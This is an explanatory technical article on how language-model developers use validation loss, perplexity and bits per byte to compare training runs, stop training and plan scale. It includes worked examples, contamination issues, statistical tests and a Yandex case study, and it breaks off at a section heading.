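# Using validation loss to select models, stop training and plan scale

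## What validation loss measures and what it is used to decide

Validation loss measures how badly a language model predicts text that its developers kept out of its training. It is averaged over a large sample of text, and lower is better. People who train language models compute it throughout a run because it takes little compute and changes smoothly. They then use it to make decisions that depend on how capable the finished model will be, which it does not measure directly.

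### Predicting the next token

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, and a program called a tokeniser splits the text into them beforehand. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, given "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and the rest to "your" and "that". A real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, most of which get almost none.

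Training repeats this over a very large body of text. At each position the model produces its probabilities, and the training program slightly changes the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that really came next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output. Nobody has to label anything, since the next token in the text is the right answer. This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and it produces the base model. Everything after that is post-training, chiefly fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks.

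### From probabilities to a loss

The loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Take the natural logarithm of that probability, flip the sign, and average over all the tokens:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and xᵢ is the i-th token. L is usually called cross-entropy loss, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose the held-out text is four tokens long and the model gave the true tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.223 and 2.303, which add up to 4.605. Dividing by four gives a loss of 1.15 nats per token.

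Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 3.16. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.16 equally likely options. "Log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. OpenAI used that term on a chart of its models published in November 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the chart's numbers using the same calculation of taking logarithms, changing the sign and averaging.

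Because of the logarithm, the loss rises sharply when a model gives a very low probability to the token that actually comes next. If the model in the example had given the last token a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, with the other three predictions unchanged, the loss would have doubled to 2.30 and the perplexity would have been 10. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would have a loss of 9.21. No model can reach a loss of zero, because people's next words are not fully predictable. The loss also depends on how the tokeniser splits the text, so comparisons across tokenisers use bits per byte, which is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes.

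### Text the model has seen and text it has not

Training loss and validation loss are calculated with the same formula, but training loss is measured on text the model is learning from and validation loss on text held out from training. Developers hold text out because a model can memorise, so a very low loss on a page it has trained on fifty times is weak evidence of how well it will predict a page it hasn't seen.

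In a run that uses each text only once, training loss and validation loss are nearly equal. The training program computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights on it, so the batch is as new to the model as the held-out text is, assuming that both come from the same sources and neither contains copies of the other. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) explains that when examples arrive in a fresh stream, each update points, on average, in the direction that reduces error on unseen examples.

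In 2019, language models were still commonly trained for many epochs, or full passes over the data. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) cites about 100 epochs for the first GPT and about 40 for BERT, Google's 2018 model. Komatsuzaki trained a 45-million-parameter model for 65,000 steps in two ways, on 45 million tokens repeated ten times and on 450 million tokens without repetition. The run without repetition needed only 20,000 steps to match the best loss of the other. It did not overfit, and its average training loss over the most recent batches was about equal to its loss on held-out text. Komatsuzaki concluded that a separate validation set was "not crucial" in this setting.

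Developers still keep a fixed held-out set because the training loss depends on which batch came up. If two runs use different mixtures of web pages, code and books, their training losses are measured on different text, so comparing the runs requires measuring both on the same held-out set.

Training loss and validation loss diverge when a model trains on the same text repeatedly. The weights have already adjusted to that text, so training loss keeps falling whether or not the model gets better at new text. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models for many epochs on samples of web text containing 10 to 100 million tokens each. Validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, while training loss kept falling. The rise began earlier in larger models. Yang et al. attribute it to the model fitting noise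 specific to the dataset, the model or the training order.

Validation loss can rise steeply when a model trains repeatedly on the same data. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a 134-million-parameter model trained on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached its best validation loss, 4.97, after about five epochs. By epoch 32 the loss was 7.80, raising perplexity from about 144 to about 2,440. This was a single run on a tiny corpus, and mild repetition of a larger corpus can be harmless. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation loss fell throughout training when the data repeated 4 times, and overfitting appeared in an extreme setting with 128 repetitions. Overfitting to repeated data is becoming a more pressing problem because the supply of good text grows more slowly than computing power, and Yang and colleagues expect data to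 become the tighter limit in the near future.

### Checkpoints, compute and the learning rate

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in a training run. Developers save checkpoints at regular intervals so that they can recover from crashes, measure the model as it develops, or go back to an earlier version.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a standard dense model, in which every weight takes part in every prediction, it is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. The company Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

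The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. A high rate moves them toward a good setting quickly, but because each update is based on one batch of text, the weights also jitter around that setting. Developers therefore lower the rate during the run, which is called learning-rate decay. They either lower it gradually along a curve or hold it steady and drop it near the end. As the updates get smaller, the jitter decreases and the loss falls, often sharply. A checkpoint from just before this fall can therefore look much worse than one from just after it, although the later one has trained on only a little more text.

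### The decisions

Validation loss is most often used to decide which run to keep. To find out whether a new data source or a change to the architecture helps, a team trains small models with and without it and keeps the better recipe. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) advises teams never to change a working recipe without such a test. It says the tests should run fast and use a metric that shows differences between the set-ups early. It also warns that gains in small tests sometimes fail to appear at full scale.

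Developers also use validation loss to decide when to stop training. If the training data repeat, validation loss can start to rise, and the best checkpoint may be much earlier than the latest one. Without repetition, the loss usually keeps falling slowly, and the developer has to judge whether the next small drop justifies more training.

Before a large run, developers also have to decide how to divide the compute between model size and training data. The compute used for SmolLM3 could instead have trained a model of 6 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens, or one of 1.5 billion on 22 trillion. Trying every split at full size would take too much compute, so developers fit formulas called scaling laws to the losses of small runs and extrapolate to larger ones.

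The newest use of validation loss is in deciding how far to scale at all. On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed the loss of base models as a measure that rival companies could share. Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. The losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of held-out material from the company's own code accompanied the proposal. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since.

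### Why not just use benchmarks?

Developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with known answers, to measure the capability of finished models, but benchmarks are awkward to use during training.

Small models often cannot do benchmark tasks. MMLU, a widely used exam of school and professional knowledge, gives four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. A billion-parameter model in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) scored 33% after a training run of 480 billion tokens. When every model a team can test scores within a few points of chance, the benchmark is of little use for comparing two training recipes. On some benchmarks, models do better than guessing only when trained with a large amount of compute.

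Validation loss can reflect improvements that are too small to change a multiple-choice score. If training raises the probability of a correct token from 0.20 to 0.24, that token's loss falls by 0.18 nats. The score on a multiple-choice question stays at zero until the model gives the right answer a higher probability than every wrong one, and then it rises to one.

The same flipping makes scores fluctuate. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested billion-parameter models at the last 30 checkpoints of training, when the models should be changing little, and found that accuracy on the science exam ARC-Challenge ranged over 1.7 percentage points. A team that compared two recipes on one checkpoint each could easily mistake a gap of that size for a real difference. Some tests are even less stable, and *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes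 dropping yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ from the development suite because models tended to alternate between favouring yes and favouring no.

Besides being steady, a metric must separate good models from bad ones, and this applies to the loss as much as to benchmarks. Heineman and colleagues also measured how widely different models' scores spread on each benchmark, and how often two small models ranked in the same order as two larger ones trained on the same pair of datasets. Neither the spread nor the noise between checkpoints predicted this agreement well alone, but the ratio of spread to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, was steady from checkpoint to checkpoint, but the models' scores were too close together to rank them with confidence.

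Finally, tests take more compute than measuring loss. To score a model on mathematics or programming, developers have it write full solutions one token at a time and then check them. The compute adds up over dozens of benchmarks and hundreds of checkpoints. Measuring the loss on a passage takes only one forward pass, with nothing to generate or grade.

### When does a lower loss mean a better model?

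All these decisions depend on whether a model with lower validation loss is also more capable. There is a decent argument for expecting it to be. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model has to pick up some arithmetic to predict the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", and has to know about Virginia Woolf to finish a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Pachocki goes much further, and sees the many techniques of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a lot of data.

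Validation loss is an average that weights every token equally, so a large gain in one ability may barely change it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model improves from giving those answers a probability of 0.1 to giving them 0.9. The model has gone from being unable to add to mostly being able to, but the loss falls by only about 0.002 nats. Slightly better predictions of web page layout could lower the loss by the same amount.

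Loss and ability do in fact come apart, in both directions. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* reports that when models train on the same data for hundreds of epochs, their validation loss typically starts to rise long before their benchmark results get worse. A developer who stopped at the minimum would have stopped too early. And in OpenAI's own figures, as the blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes, there is little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which the loss of a base model cannot register. (A change of tokeniser between the two may also blur the comparison.)

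A lower validation loss can be good evidence of a better model or almost none, depending largely on what else differs between the models. If two runs use the same data, tokeniser and architecture, a gap in loss has few explanations other than one model being better. The model with the lower loss may just have trained on text more like the held-out set when the training data differs.

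## Setting up a loss measurement that can be trusted

Changing the held-out text, the length of the passages or the unit of the loss can change which of two models has the lower loss. Teams therefore need to fix these choices before they see any results, and keep them fixed for as long as they want to compare new results with old ones.

### Choosing the text

The easiest validation set to make is a random slice of the training corpus, but it changes along with the training data. If a team adds code to the training mixture and then takes a new slice, the validation set will include the added code too. A fixed set from several sources avoids this. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed set of 18,523 documents from web crawls, books, academic papers, Reddit, code and Wikipedia. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 also used this validation set during training.

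The choice of validation text can change which training corpus looks better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined models trained either on C4, a filtered crawl of English web pages, or on RedPajama, which adds sources such as Wikipedia and academic papers. RedPajama looked like the better corpus for CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, when C4 was the validation text, but C4 looked better when the validation text was code.

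### Keeping training data out of it

A model may have trained on copies of the documents set aside for validation, because the web contains many duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that 4.6% of validation examples in C4 and 14.4% in RealNews, a corpus of news articles, had a near-duplicate in the training set.

If copies of memorised pages make up 4.6% of the validation tokens and the model's loss on them is 1.0 instead of 2.5, the average loss drops by 0.07 nats. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on a model for Yandex's Alice assistant, reports a gain of about 0.02 from a new attention mechanism, which is less than a third of that drop.

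Copies of validation text in the training data lower the loss by a similar amount for two runs on the same data, so they have a limited effect on that comparison. They can distort experiments that change the data more. *D4* (2023), a study of how to select training documents, found that validation passages close to the training text seemed to be easy for the model, and became hard once the selection had removed the similar training text. A team could reject a good filter only because deleting the copies raised the validation loss.

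For *Paloma*, a collection of held-out text for measuring loss, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) removed the overlap from the training data. They searched the training corpus for exact copies of each evaluation paragraph, skipping paragraphs of fewer than 13 words or symbols because these can match by coincidence. If any paragraph in a training document matched, they deleted the whole document. This removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of the documents in each of six well-known corpora.

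The method misses paraphrases and tends to delete long documents that people often quote, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Magnusson and colleagues did not apply it to code, where short lines repeat constantly, and they advise caution in using it for models meant for the public. One attraction of a private validation set, like the one OpenAI drew from its own code, is that it avoids much of the contamination problem.

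### Scoring every model the same way

Models usually predict a token better when they have more of the preceding text, so the loss depends on how the evaluation program arranges documents into inputs. The program can feed in documents one at a time or pack several into one input. It can split long documents into separate windows, or overlap the windows so that the tokens after each split still have preceding text. Magnusson and colleagues feed in documents one at a time, which they think is closer to how people use models, and don't overlap the windows, which saves compute. Document length still affected their results. Perplexity was high on short posts from the social network Gab and lower on long 4chan threads, and they attribute most of this difference to the longer threads giving the model more context.

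Window length alone can change the measured loss substantially. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compares models that read bytes with models that read tokens. One checkpoint scored 0.600 bits per byte on code under the study's matched procedure and 0.843 on fixed windows of 2,048 bytes. The model's usual 512 tokens covered about 900 bytes of code, so the longer windows were far outside the range it had trained on.

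The researchers in the same study caught other scoring errors, whose effects varied widely. Leaving the first token unscored changed the gap between models by at most 0.001. Counting the bytes of a slightly different string gave 0.9792 instead of 0.9774. Mishandling a trailing space in LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, made the byte model look three times as good as the token model, with scores of 0.293 and 0.093. After the correction, the two were about level, at 0.236 and 0.240.

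Teams also have to decide which weights to score. Marin, an open project, tracked both the latest weights and a running average of recent ones while training an 8-billion-parameter model. While the learning rate was high, the average scored better on C4 by a steady 0.015 bits per byte. If a team compared one run's averaged weights with another run's latest weights, the measured difference in loss would include that gap.

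Some methods change the weights during scoring. In 2026 OpenAI ran a contest for the lowest loss on a fixed set of web text, with the model and its training code limited to 16 megabytes in total. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes an entry that scored a chunk of a document, trained on that chunk, and then scored the next. The rules allowed this because the model trained on each chunk only after scoring it. But the resulting loss measures the model together with its adaptation method, so a team can't fairly compare it with the loss of a model whose weights stay fixed.

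### Bits per byte

A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is just as good.

Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text itself. If a text has N tokens and B bytes, and the loss is L nats per token, the total loss is N × L nats. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats. Therefore:

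bits per byte = (N × L) / (B × ln 2) = L / (bytes per token × ln 2)

Here are two models scored on the same million bytes:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, nats per token | 2.40 | 2.70 |
| Bytes per token | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Tokens in the text | 250,000 | 217,391 |
| Total loss, nats | 600,000 | 586,957 |
| Bits per byte | 0.866 | 0.847 |

Model B predicts the text better than model A, even though its loss per token is 12.5% higher. B has 13% fewer tokens to predict, so its total loss on the text is lower.

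The byte count has to come from the original text. Dividing by bytes favors some languages over others. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Russian letter takes two, so the loss on Russian text is divided by a larger number for the same content. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing languages by bits per sentence on translations of the same sentences.

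Bits per byte still depends partly on the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. If the vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes, the loss is 8 bits per token, which is also 8 bits per byte. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens averaging four bytes each, the loss is 16 bits per token but only 4 bits per byte. The second model scores better without any training because its tokeniser was built from common strings in real text. On English web pages, Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models scored best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

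A team can reasonably credit each model with its tokeniser when choosing between two finished models, but not when measuring how much each model learned. Subtracting each tokeniser's untrained score creates a different problem, because two models that make identical predictions can then get different scores. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric avoids both problems while also giving the best score only to the true distribution of the text.

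The simplest solution is to keep one tokeniser throughout, as Magnusson and colleagues recommend wherever it's possible.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two models' losses differ by 0.010 nats per token on 2,000 held-out documents. Another sample of documents would give a slightly different gap, and the team needs to know whether that gap could plausibly have the opposite sign.

Documents vary much more than models do. A page of boilerplate may have a loss of 1.5 and a page of poetry 3.5, whichever model reads it. Say the standard deviation across documents is 0.50 nats for each model. If the team treats the two averages as independent, the standard error of the gap is

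√(0.50²/2000 + 0.50²/2000) = 0.016

which is larger than the gap itself.

But both models read the same documents, and mostly find the same ones hard. A paired comparison subtracts one model's loss from the other's on each document and works with the differences. If the two models' losses have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the differences is

√(0.50² + 0.50² − 2ρ × 0.50 × 0.50)

With ρ = 0.995, plausible for two similar models, this is 0.05. The standard error falls to 0.05/√2000 = 0.0011, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.008 to 0.012. The difference is now clear, although the unpaired test did not detect it in the same losses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these paired standard errors for benchmarks, which have far fewer items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates that, without pairing, two models scoring around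 50% on a 164-question benchmark would have to differ by 11 percentage points to pass the usual significance test.

The calculation uses documents as its unit because the tokens within a document are not independent. A model that misjudges the topic of an article will do worse on hundreds of its tokens. If the 2,000 documents contain two million tokens, a team that treats each token as a separate observation will usually get a standard error that is much too small. Treating documents as independent causes the same problem when many of them come from one website. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out a clustered standard error that corrects for this by adding the covariance between items in the same group.

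Averaging per-document losses gives a short post as much weight as a book, whereas the usual validation loss weights every token equally. To estimate the error in the gap between two models' usual losses, let Dᵢ be the difference between their total losses on document i, and Tᵢ the number of tokens in that document. The gap is g = ΣDᵢ/ΣTᵢ, and its standard error is approximately √(Σ(Dᵢ − gTᵢ)²) / ΣTᵢ. If the models use different tokenisers, Tᵢ is the number of bytes instead.

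Magnusson and colleagues found that the variance of perplexity fell steadily as they sampled more text, and chose to sample at least a million tokens per source and 100,000 per domain. They note that a few dozen documents can reach that count when the domain is books, so the number of documents deserves as much attention as the number of tokens. These sample sizes don't account for variation between random seeds, which can make two runs of the same recipe differ in loss on any set of documents.

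### What an average over sources hides

Suppose a validation set is 90% web text and 10% code. A change to the training recipe lowers the loss on web text by 0.02 nats and raises it on code by 0.10. The average loss falls by 0.008 nats, so a team that looks only at the average would adopt the change even though it makes the model much worse at code.

Magnusson and colleagues built Paloma in response to this concern. When it appeared in 2023, researchers commonly reported perplexity on a single body of held-out text. Paloma divides 16 sources into 546 domains, such as individual subreddits, programming languages and academic fields. The team also trained six models of a billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens each, varying only the training corpus.

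Between 20 billion and 150 billion training tokens, the model trained on C4 got worse on 65 domains, and the one trained on mC4, a related web crawl, got worse on 43. The C4 model ended with a perplexity of up to 391,171 on arXiv papers, probably because C4's filters had removed nearly everything that looked like LaTeX or code. The models trained partly on curated sources such as books and papers improved much more evenly.

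Average loss can also fall while the loss on some tokens rises. In a 7-billion-parameter model, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for about half of the total loss because those tokens are so common. The model had lower perplexity than its 1-billion-parameter counterpart in every domain, yet the smaller model did better on between 8.5% and 32% of the vocabulary, depending on the source, and mostly on rare tokens.

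A change in one domain's loss can have a trivial cause, though, so per-domain losses are most useful as a prompt to read the text. When Marin lengthened its learning-rate decay periods, the loss fell on several Paloma sources but rose sharply on others, including Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. The team traced the rise to trailing spaces in some of Paloma's texts. Marin's training data lacked these spaces, and the longer decay had made the model assign them a lower probability. Later, the loss on C4 rose during a phase that produced good benchmark results. The team suspects formatting there too, but did not investigate.

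### Yandex's test of its own validation set

Even a clean, well-sampled loss can lead to poor decisions if the validation text has little to do with what the developers want from the model. Yandex documented a case of this in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026). The model has 80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token.

Yandex needed to choose a learning rate and a batch size (the number of tokens the model processes before each update) for its full training run. It trained models of about 5 and 10 billion parameters on 100 to 600 billion tokens, varying both settings. For each combination of model size and data, it fitted a surface to the validation losses and took the lowest point as the best setting. It then extrapolated from these points to the full run. The validation set was a held-out part of the training corpus, as is conventional.

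To check the prediction, Yandex trained two models on 2 trillion tokens each. One used the predicted batch size of 16 million tokens and a learning rate of 7.8 × 10⁻⁴. The other used half that batch size and a learning rate recalculated to match, 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. Halving the batch size raised the average benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%, which should not have happened if the predicted size had been close to the best. Of 59 benchmarks, ten improved significantly, one got significantly worse and 48 showed no significant change. With that many tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three significant results, split between better and worse.

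Yandex then ranked its models by validation loss and by average benchmark score, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was 42% when loss was measured on held-out training documents, 94% on a selected set of code, 93% on text from benchmarks, and 87% on selected web pages. Yandex doesn't define the agreement score. If it is the share of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, 42% is slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

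Changing the validation text also changed the choice of learning rate. At a batch size of 33 million tokens, the original validation set gave a learning rate of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴. No single replacement was clearly the best, so Yandex averaged the predictions from several of the strongest and got 8.2 × 10⁻⁴, with a standard deviation of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴. It used that rate for the final model, after adding a penalty on large activations to prevent a spike in the loss.

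The benefit is harder to judge than you would expect from the agreement figures. In another set of runs on 2 trillion tokens, the overall benchmark average was 69.1 with the new settings and 68.6 with Yandex's baseline settings. Mathematics scores rose by 3.3 points, but programming fell by 1.3 and a group of reasoning exams fell by 1.0. Yandex did not directly compare the two predicted learning rates in these runs.

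### What it costs to select text by its benchmark agreement

The 42% and the 94% are not quite comparable, because Yandex chose the code set for its agreement with programming benchmarks but did not select the first set that way. Anyone who tries enough candidate sets on a small group of models will find one that agrees well by luck. A fair test measures the agreement on models, and preferably also on benchmarks, that played no part in the choice.

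Selecting validation text by its agreement with benchmarks also brings back the problems that led developers to use loss. To rank the candidate sets, a team has to run benchmarks on many models, including small ones that may score close to chance. If the benchmarks reward a particular answer format or neglect an ability, the selected text will probably share that bias. Once a team has chosen a loss for its agreement with a benchmark, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that a model has improved.

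Magnusson and colleagues warn against finding the domains where perplexity correlates with a favourite task and then optimising for them. Among their six models, perplexity on C4 had a rank correlation of −0.77 with the common-sense test HellaSwag, while perplexity on RedPajama had a rank correlation of +0.94. Six models are too few for firm conclusions, and their benchmark rankings were unstable from one checkpoint to the next.

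Leaving the validation set unexamined is also risky. In Marin's short experiments, adding more "high-quality" text such as academic papers and Wikipedia consistently lowered the loss on similar held-out text but did not improve results on tasks. The team attributes this to such text containing fewer multiple-choice questions and other task-like material than the wider web. It seems reasonable to select the validation text once, using benchmarks that cover the model's intended uses, then freeze the set and hold back some benchmarks as a check.

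### Loss on reference answers

A compromise is to measure the loss on the answers to benchmark questions. The evaluation program gives the model a question followed by a correct written answer, and counts the loss only on the answer. Like ordinary validation loss, this measure takes little compute and is smooth.

Heineman and colleagues compared this loss, in bits per byte, with the usual scores on 30 benchmarks. Switching from the usual score to the loss raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP (short programming tasks). On a collection of harder mathematics problems, the order of 150-million-parameter models matched that of billion-parameter models in 51% of pairs when ranked by exact answers, and in 90% when ranked by the loss on reference solutions. Rankings became more consistent on 90% of benchmarks.

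As Heineman and colleagues define it, this test ranks small and large models on the same metric. It therefore shows that the ranking by loss on answers persists as models grow, but not whether the model with the lower loss also solves more problems. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. The paper used the likelihood of reference solutions to predict how often models would solve GSM8K problems, and the fit was visibly tighter than with training compute.

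The method has a weakness, which Schaeffer and Koyejo make precise by splitting the loss on an answer into three parts. Suppose the question is which piece of equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs, and the answer is "breathing mask". The first part of the loss depends on how likely the model is to give any of the listed options, the second on how likely it is to pick the right one of those, and the third on how likely it is to word that option in exactly this way. A multiple-choice score depends only on the second part. Across 49 models with different tokenisers, they found that most of the difference in loss came from the first. For solutions to mathematics and programming problems, the wording matters too, because a model may be more likely to produce a different correct solution from the one in the answer key.

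This matters less when the models share a tokeniser and similar training data, since the first and third parts are then likely to be similar. It matters a lot if one model has trained on text laid out like the benchmark, because its loss on the answers can fall while its choices stay the same. On multiple-choice questions, a team can check for this by also measuring the loss on the wrong answers. If the loss falls equally on right and wrong answers, the model has learned the format.

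## Choosing between runs that share data and architecture

Runs that share their training data, tokeniser and architecture differ only in their optimiser or hyperparameters. The optimiser is the rule that turns the errors on each batch into changes to the weights, and hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. These runs are the simplest to compare by validation loss, but it is still easy to pick the wrong one, usually because one run was at a later stage than the other or because the gap between them was due to chance.

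### A fair comparison

Runs should have trained on the same number of tokens and reached the same stage of learning-rate decay when their validation losses are compared. Comparing them at the end of training is safest. If only one run has finished its decay, the difference in their losses mostly reflects the decay.

Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds. The seed determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training data, so two runs of one recipe end at slightly different losses. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, trained a 25-million-parameter model with three seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats. With that much variation, the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.001 = 0.0014, and averaging four seeds per setting halves it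 to 0.0007. *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that the error bars on its early single-run sweeps cover only sampling error from the choice of evaluation batches, not variation between seeds, and it supports those sweeps with replicated runs.

The team should also decide in advance the smallest gap it will act on. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tried every value on a grid for one hyperparameter at a time, holding the others fixed, and adopted a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. For one small model, a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch then lowered it to 3.263. If their losses also varied by about 0.001 between seeds, a useless change would pass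 the threshold about 2% of the time, and a search over 60 useless values would adopt one on average.

### Which optimiser is faster?

AdamW was the standard optimiser for language models for years, though many papers reported alternatives that trained 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues compared it with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimiser separately and trained the models on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. To convert a gap in loss into a speed-up, they fitted a curve of AdamW's final loss against training tokens. If a new optimiser needs 10 billion tokens to reach a loss that AdamW would reach with 13 billion, its speed-up is 1.3.

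No alternative optimiser trained more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the advantage reported in earlier papers came from badly tuned baselines. In one widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate made AdamW nearly twice as fast. Giving both optimisers identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. The optimiser Lion worked best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

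The speed-ups also shrank as the models grew, from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that at 7 billion parameters Muon, the best optimiser in most of the small tests, would end with a slightly higher loss than AdamW, though Wen and colleagues trained nothing that large. Muon led at up to four times the usual number of tokens, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. In the largest runs, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on ten benchmarks, averaging 66.98% to AdamW's 67.15%.

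The optimisers' loss curves sometimes crossed more than once during learning-rate decay, so comparing them before the end of training could have given a different ranking. Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only final checkpoints. Even then, the ranking can depend on the set-up. A concurrent study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Mars, another of the alternatives, above Muon, and Wen's team attributes the disagreement largely to that study's much smaller batches.

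### Why loss curves cross

The jitter caused by a high learning rate goes away when the rate decays, but the progress made at that rate remains. A run with a high rate can therefore have a higher loss than the other runs for most of training and still end with the lowest.

A toy formula with invented numbers shows how:

loss = 2.60 + 0.10/√S + 0.20r

Here r is the current learning rate in arbitrary units, and S is the rate added up over the run so far, with the whole budget counting as 1. The term with S represents progress and the term with r represents jitter. Suppose every run holds its peak rate for 80% of the budget and then lowers it in a straight line to zero. Four peak rates give these losses:

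| Peak rate | At 1/8 of budget | At 1/4 | At 1/2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.100 | 2.983 | 2.900 | 2.749 |
| 0.6 | 3.085 | 2.978 | 2.903 | 2.736 |
| 1.0 | 3.083 | 3.000 | 2.941 | 2.705 |
| 1.6 | 3.144 | 3.078 | 3.032 | 2.683 |

Halfway through training, the runs rank in the exact reverse of their final order. The formula omits the instability caused by too high a learning rate, so in practice the highest rate does not always end with the lowest loss. Other settings can also make loss curves cross. Wen and colleagues show a case in which changing only the weight decay made the loss fall faster at first and level off sooner.

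### Dropping weak runs early

Training every candidate to the end takes a lot of compute, and most candidates lose. Successive halving is a standard way to save some of it. Suppose a team starts 16 runs, keeps the best 8 at 1/8 of the budget, the best 4 at 1/4 and the best 2 at 1/2, and trains those two to the end. In units of one full run, the compute is:

- 16 runs for the first eighth: 2
- 8 runs for the next eighth: 1
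- 4 runs for the next quarter: 1
- 2 runs for the last half: 1

The total is 5 full runs instead of 16.

Dropping the worse half of the runs at each cut finds the best run if that run is in the better half every time. Loss curves that cross can break that condition. For example, if the 16 runs follow the toy formula with peak rates of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.6, the first cut keeps rates 0.5 to 1.2, the second keeps 0.5 to 0.8, and the third keeps 0.5 and 0.6. The procedure then chooses 0.6, with a loss of 2.736. The run at 1.6 would have reached 2.683, but it was in 13th place at the first cut. The gap of 0.053 is more than 17 times the threshold that Wen and colleagues used.

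One remedy is to copy every surviving run at each cut, quickly decay the copies' learning rates to zero, and rank the copies while the originals stay paused at the full rate. If each decay adds 20% to the steps taken so far, the three rounds add the compute of 1.2 full runs, for a total of 6.2. This keeps the right run every time in the toy example, but it is less reliable in practice because short and long runs can have different best settings even after decay.

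Developers of large models have chosen between runs by picking the one doing best early in training. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling with Collapse* that the team behind the open model Falcon chose its learning rate by continuing whichever run was doing best after warm-up. Bergsma's team tested this rule on sweeps of weight decay. It worked early in training for a 3.3-billion-parameter model but failed for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The team proposes ranking runs by their predicted final loss instead.

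### Predicting the final loss from the schedule

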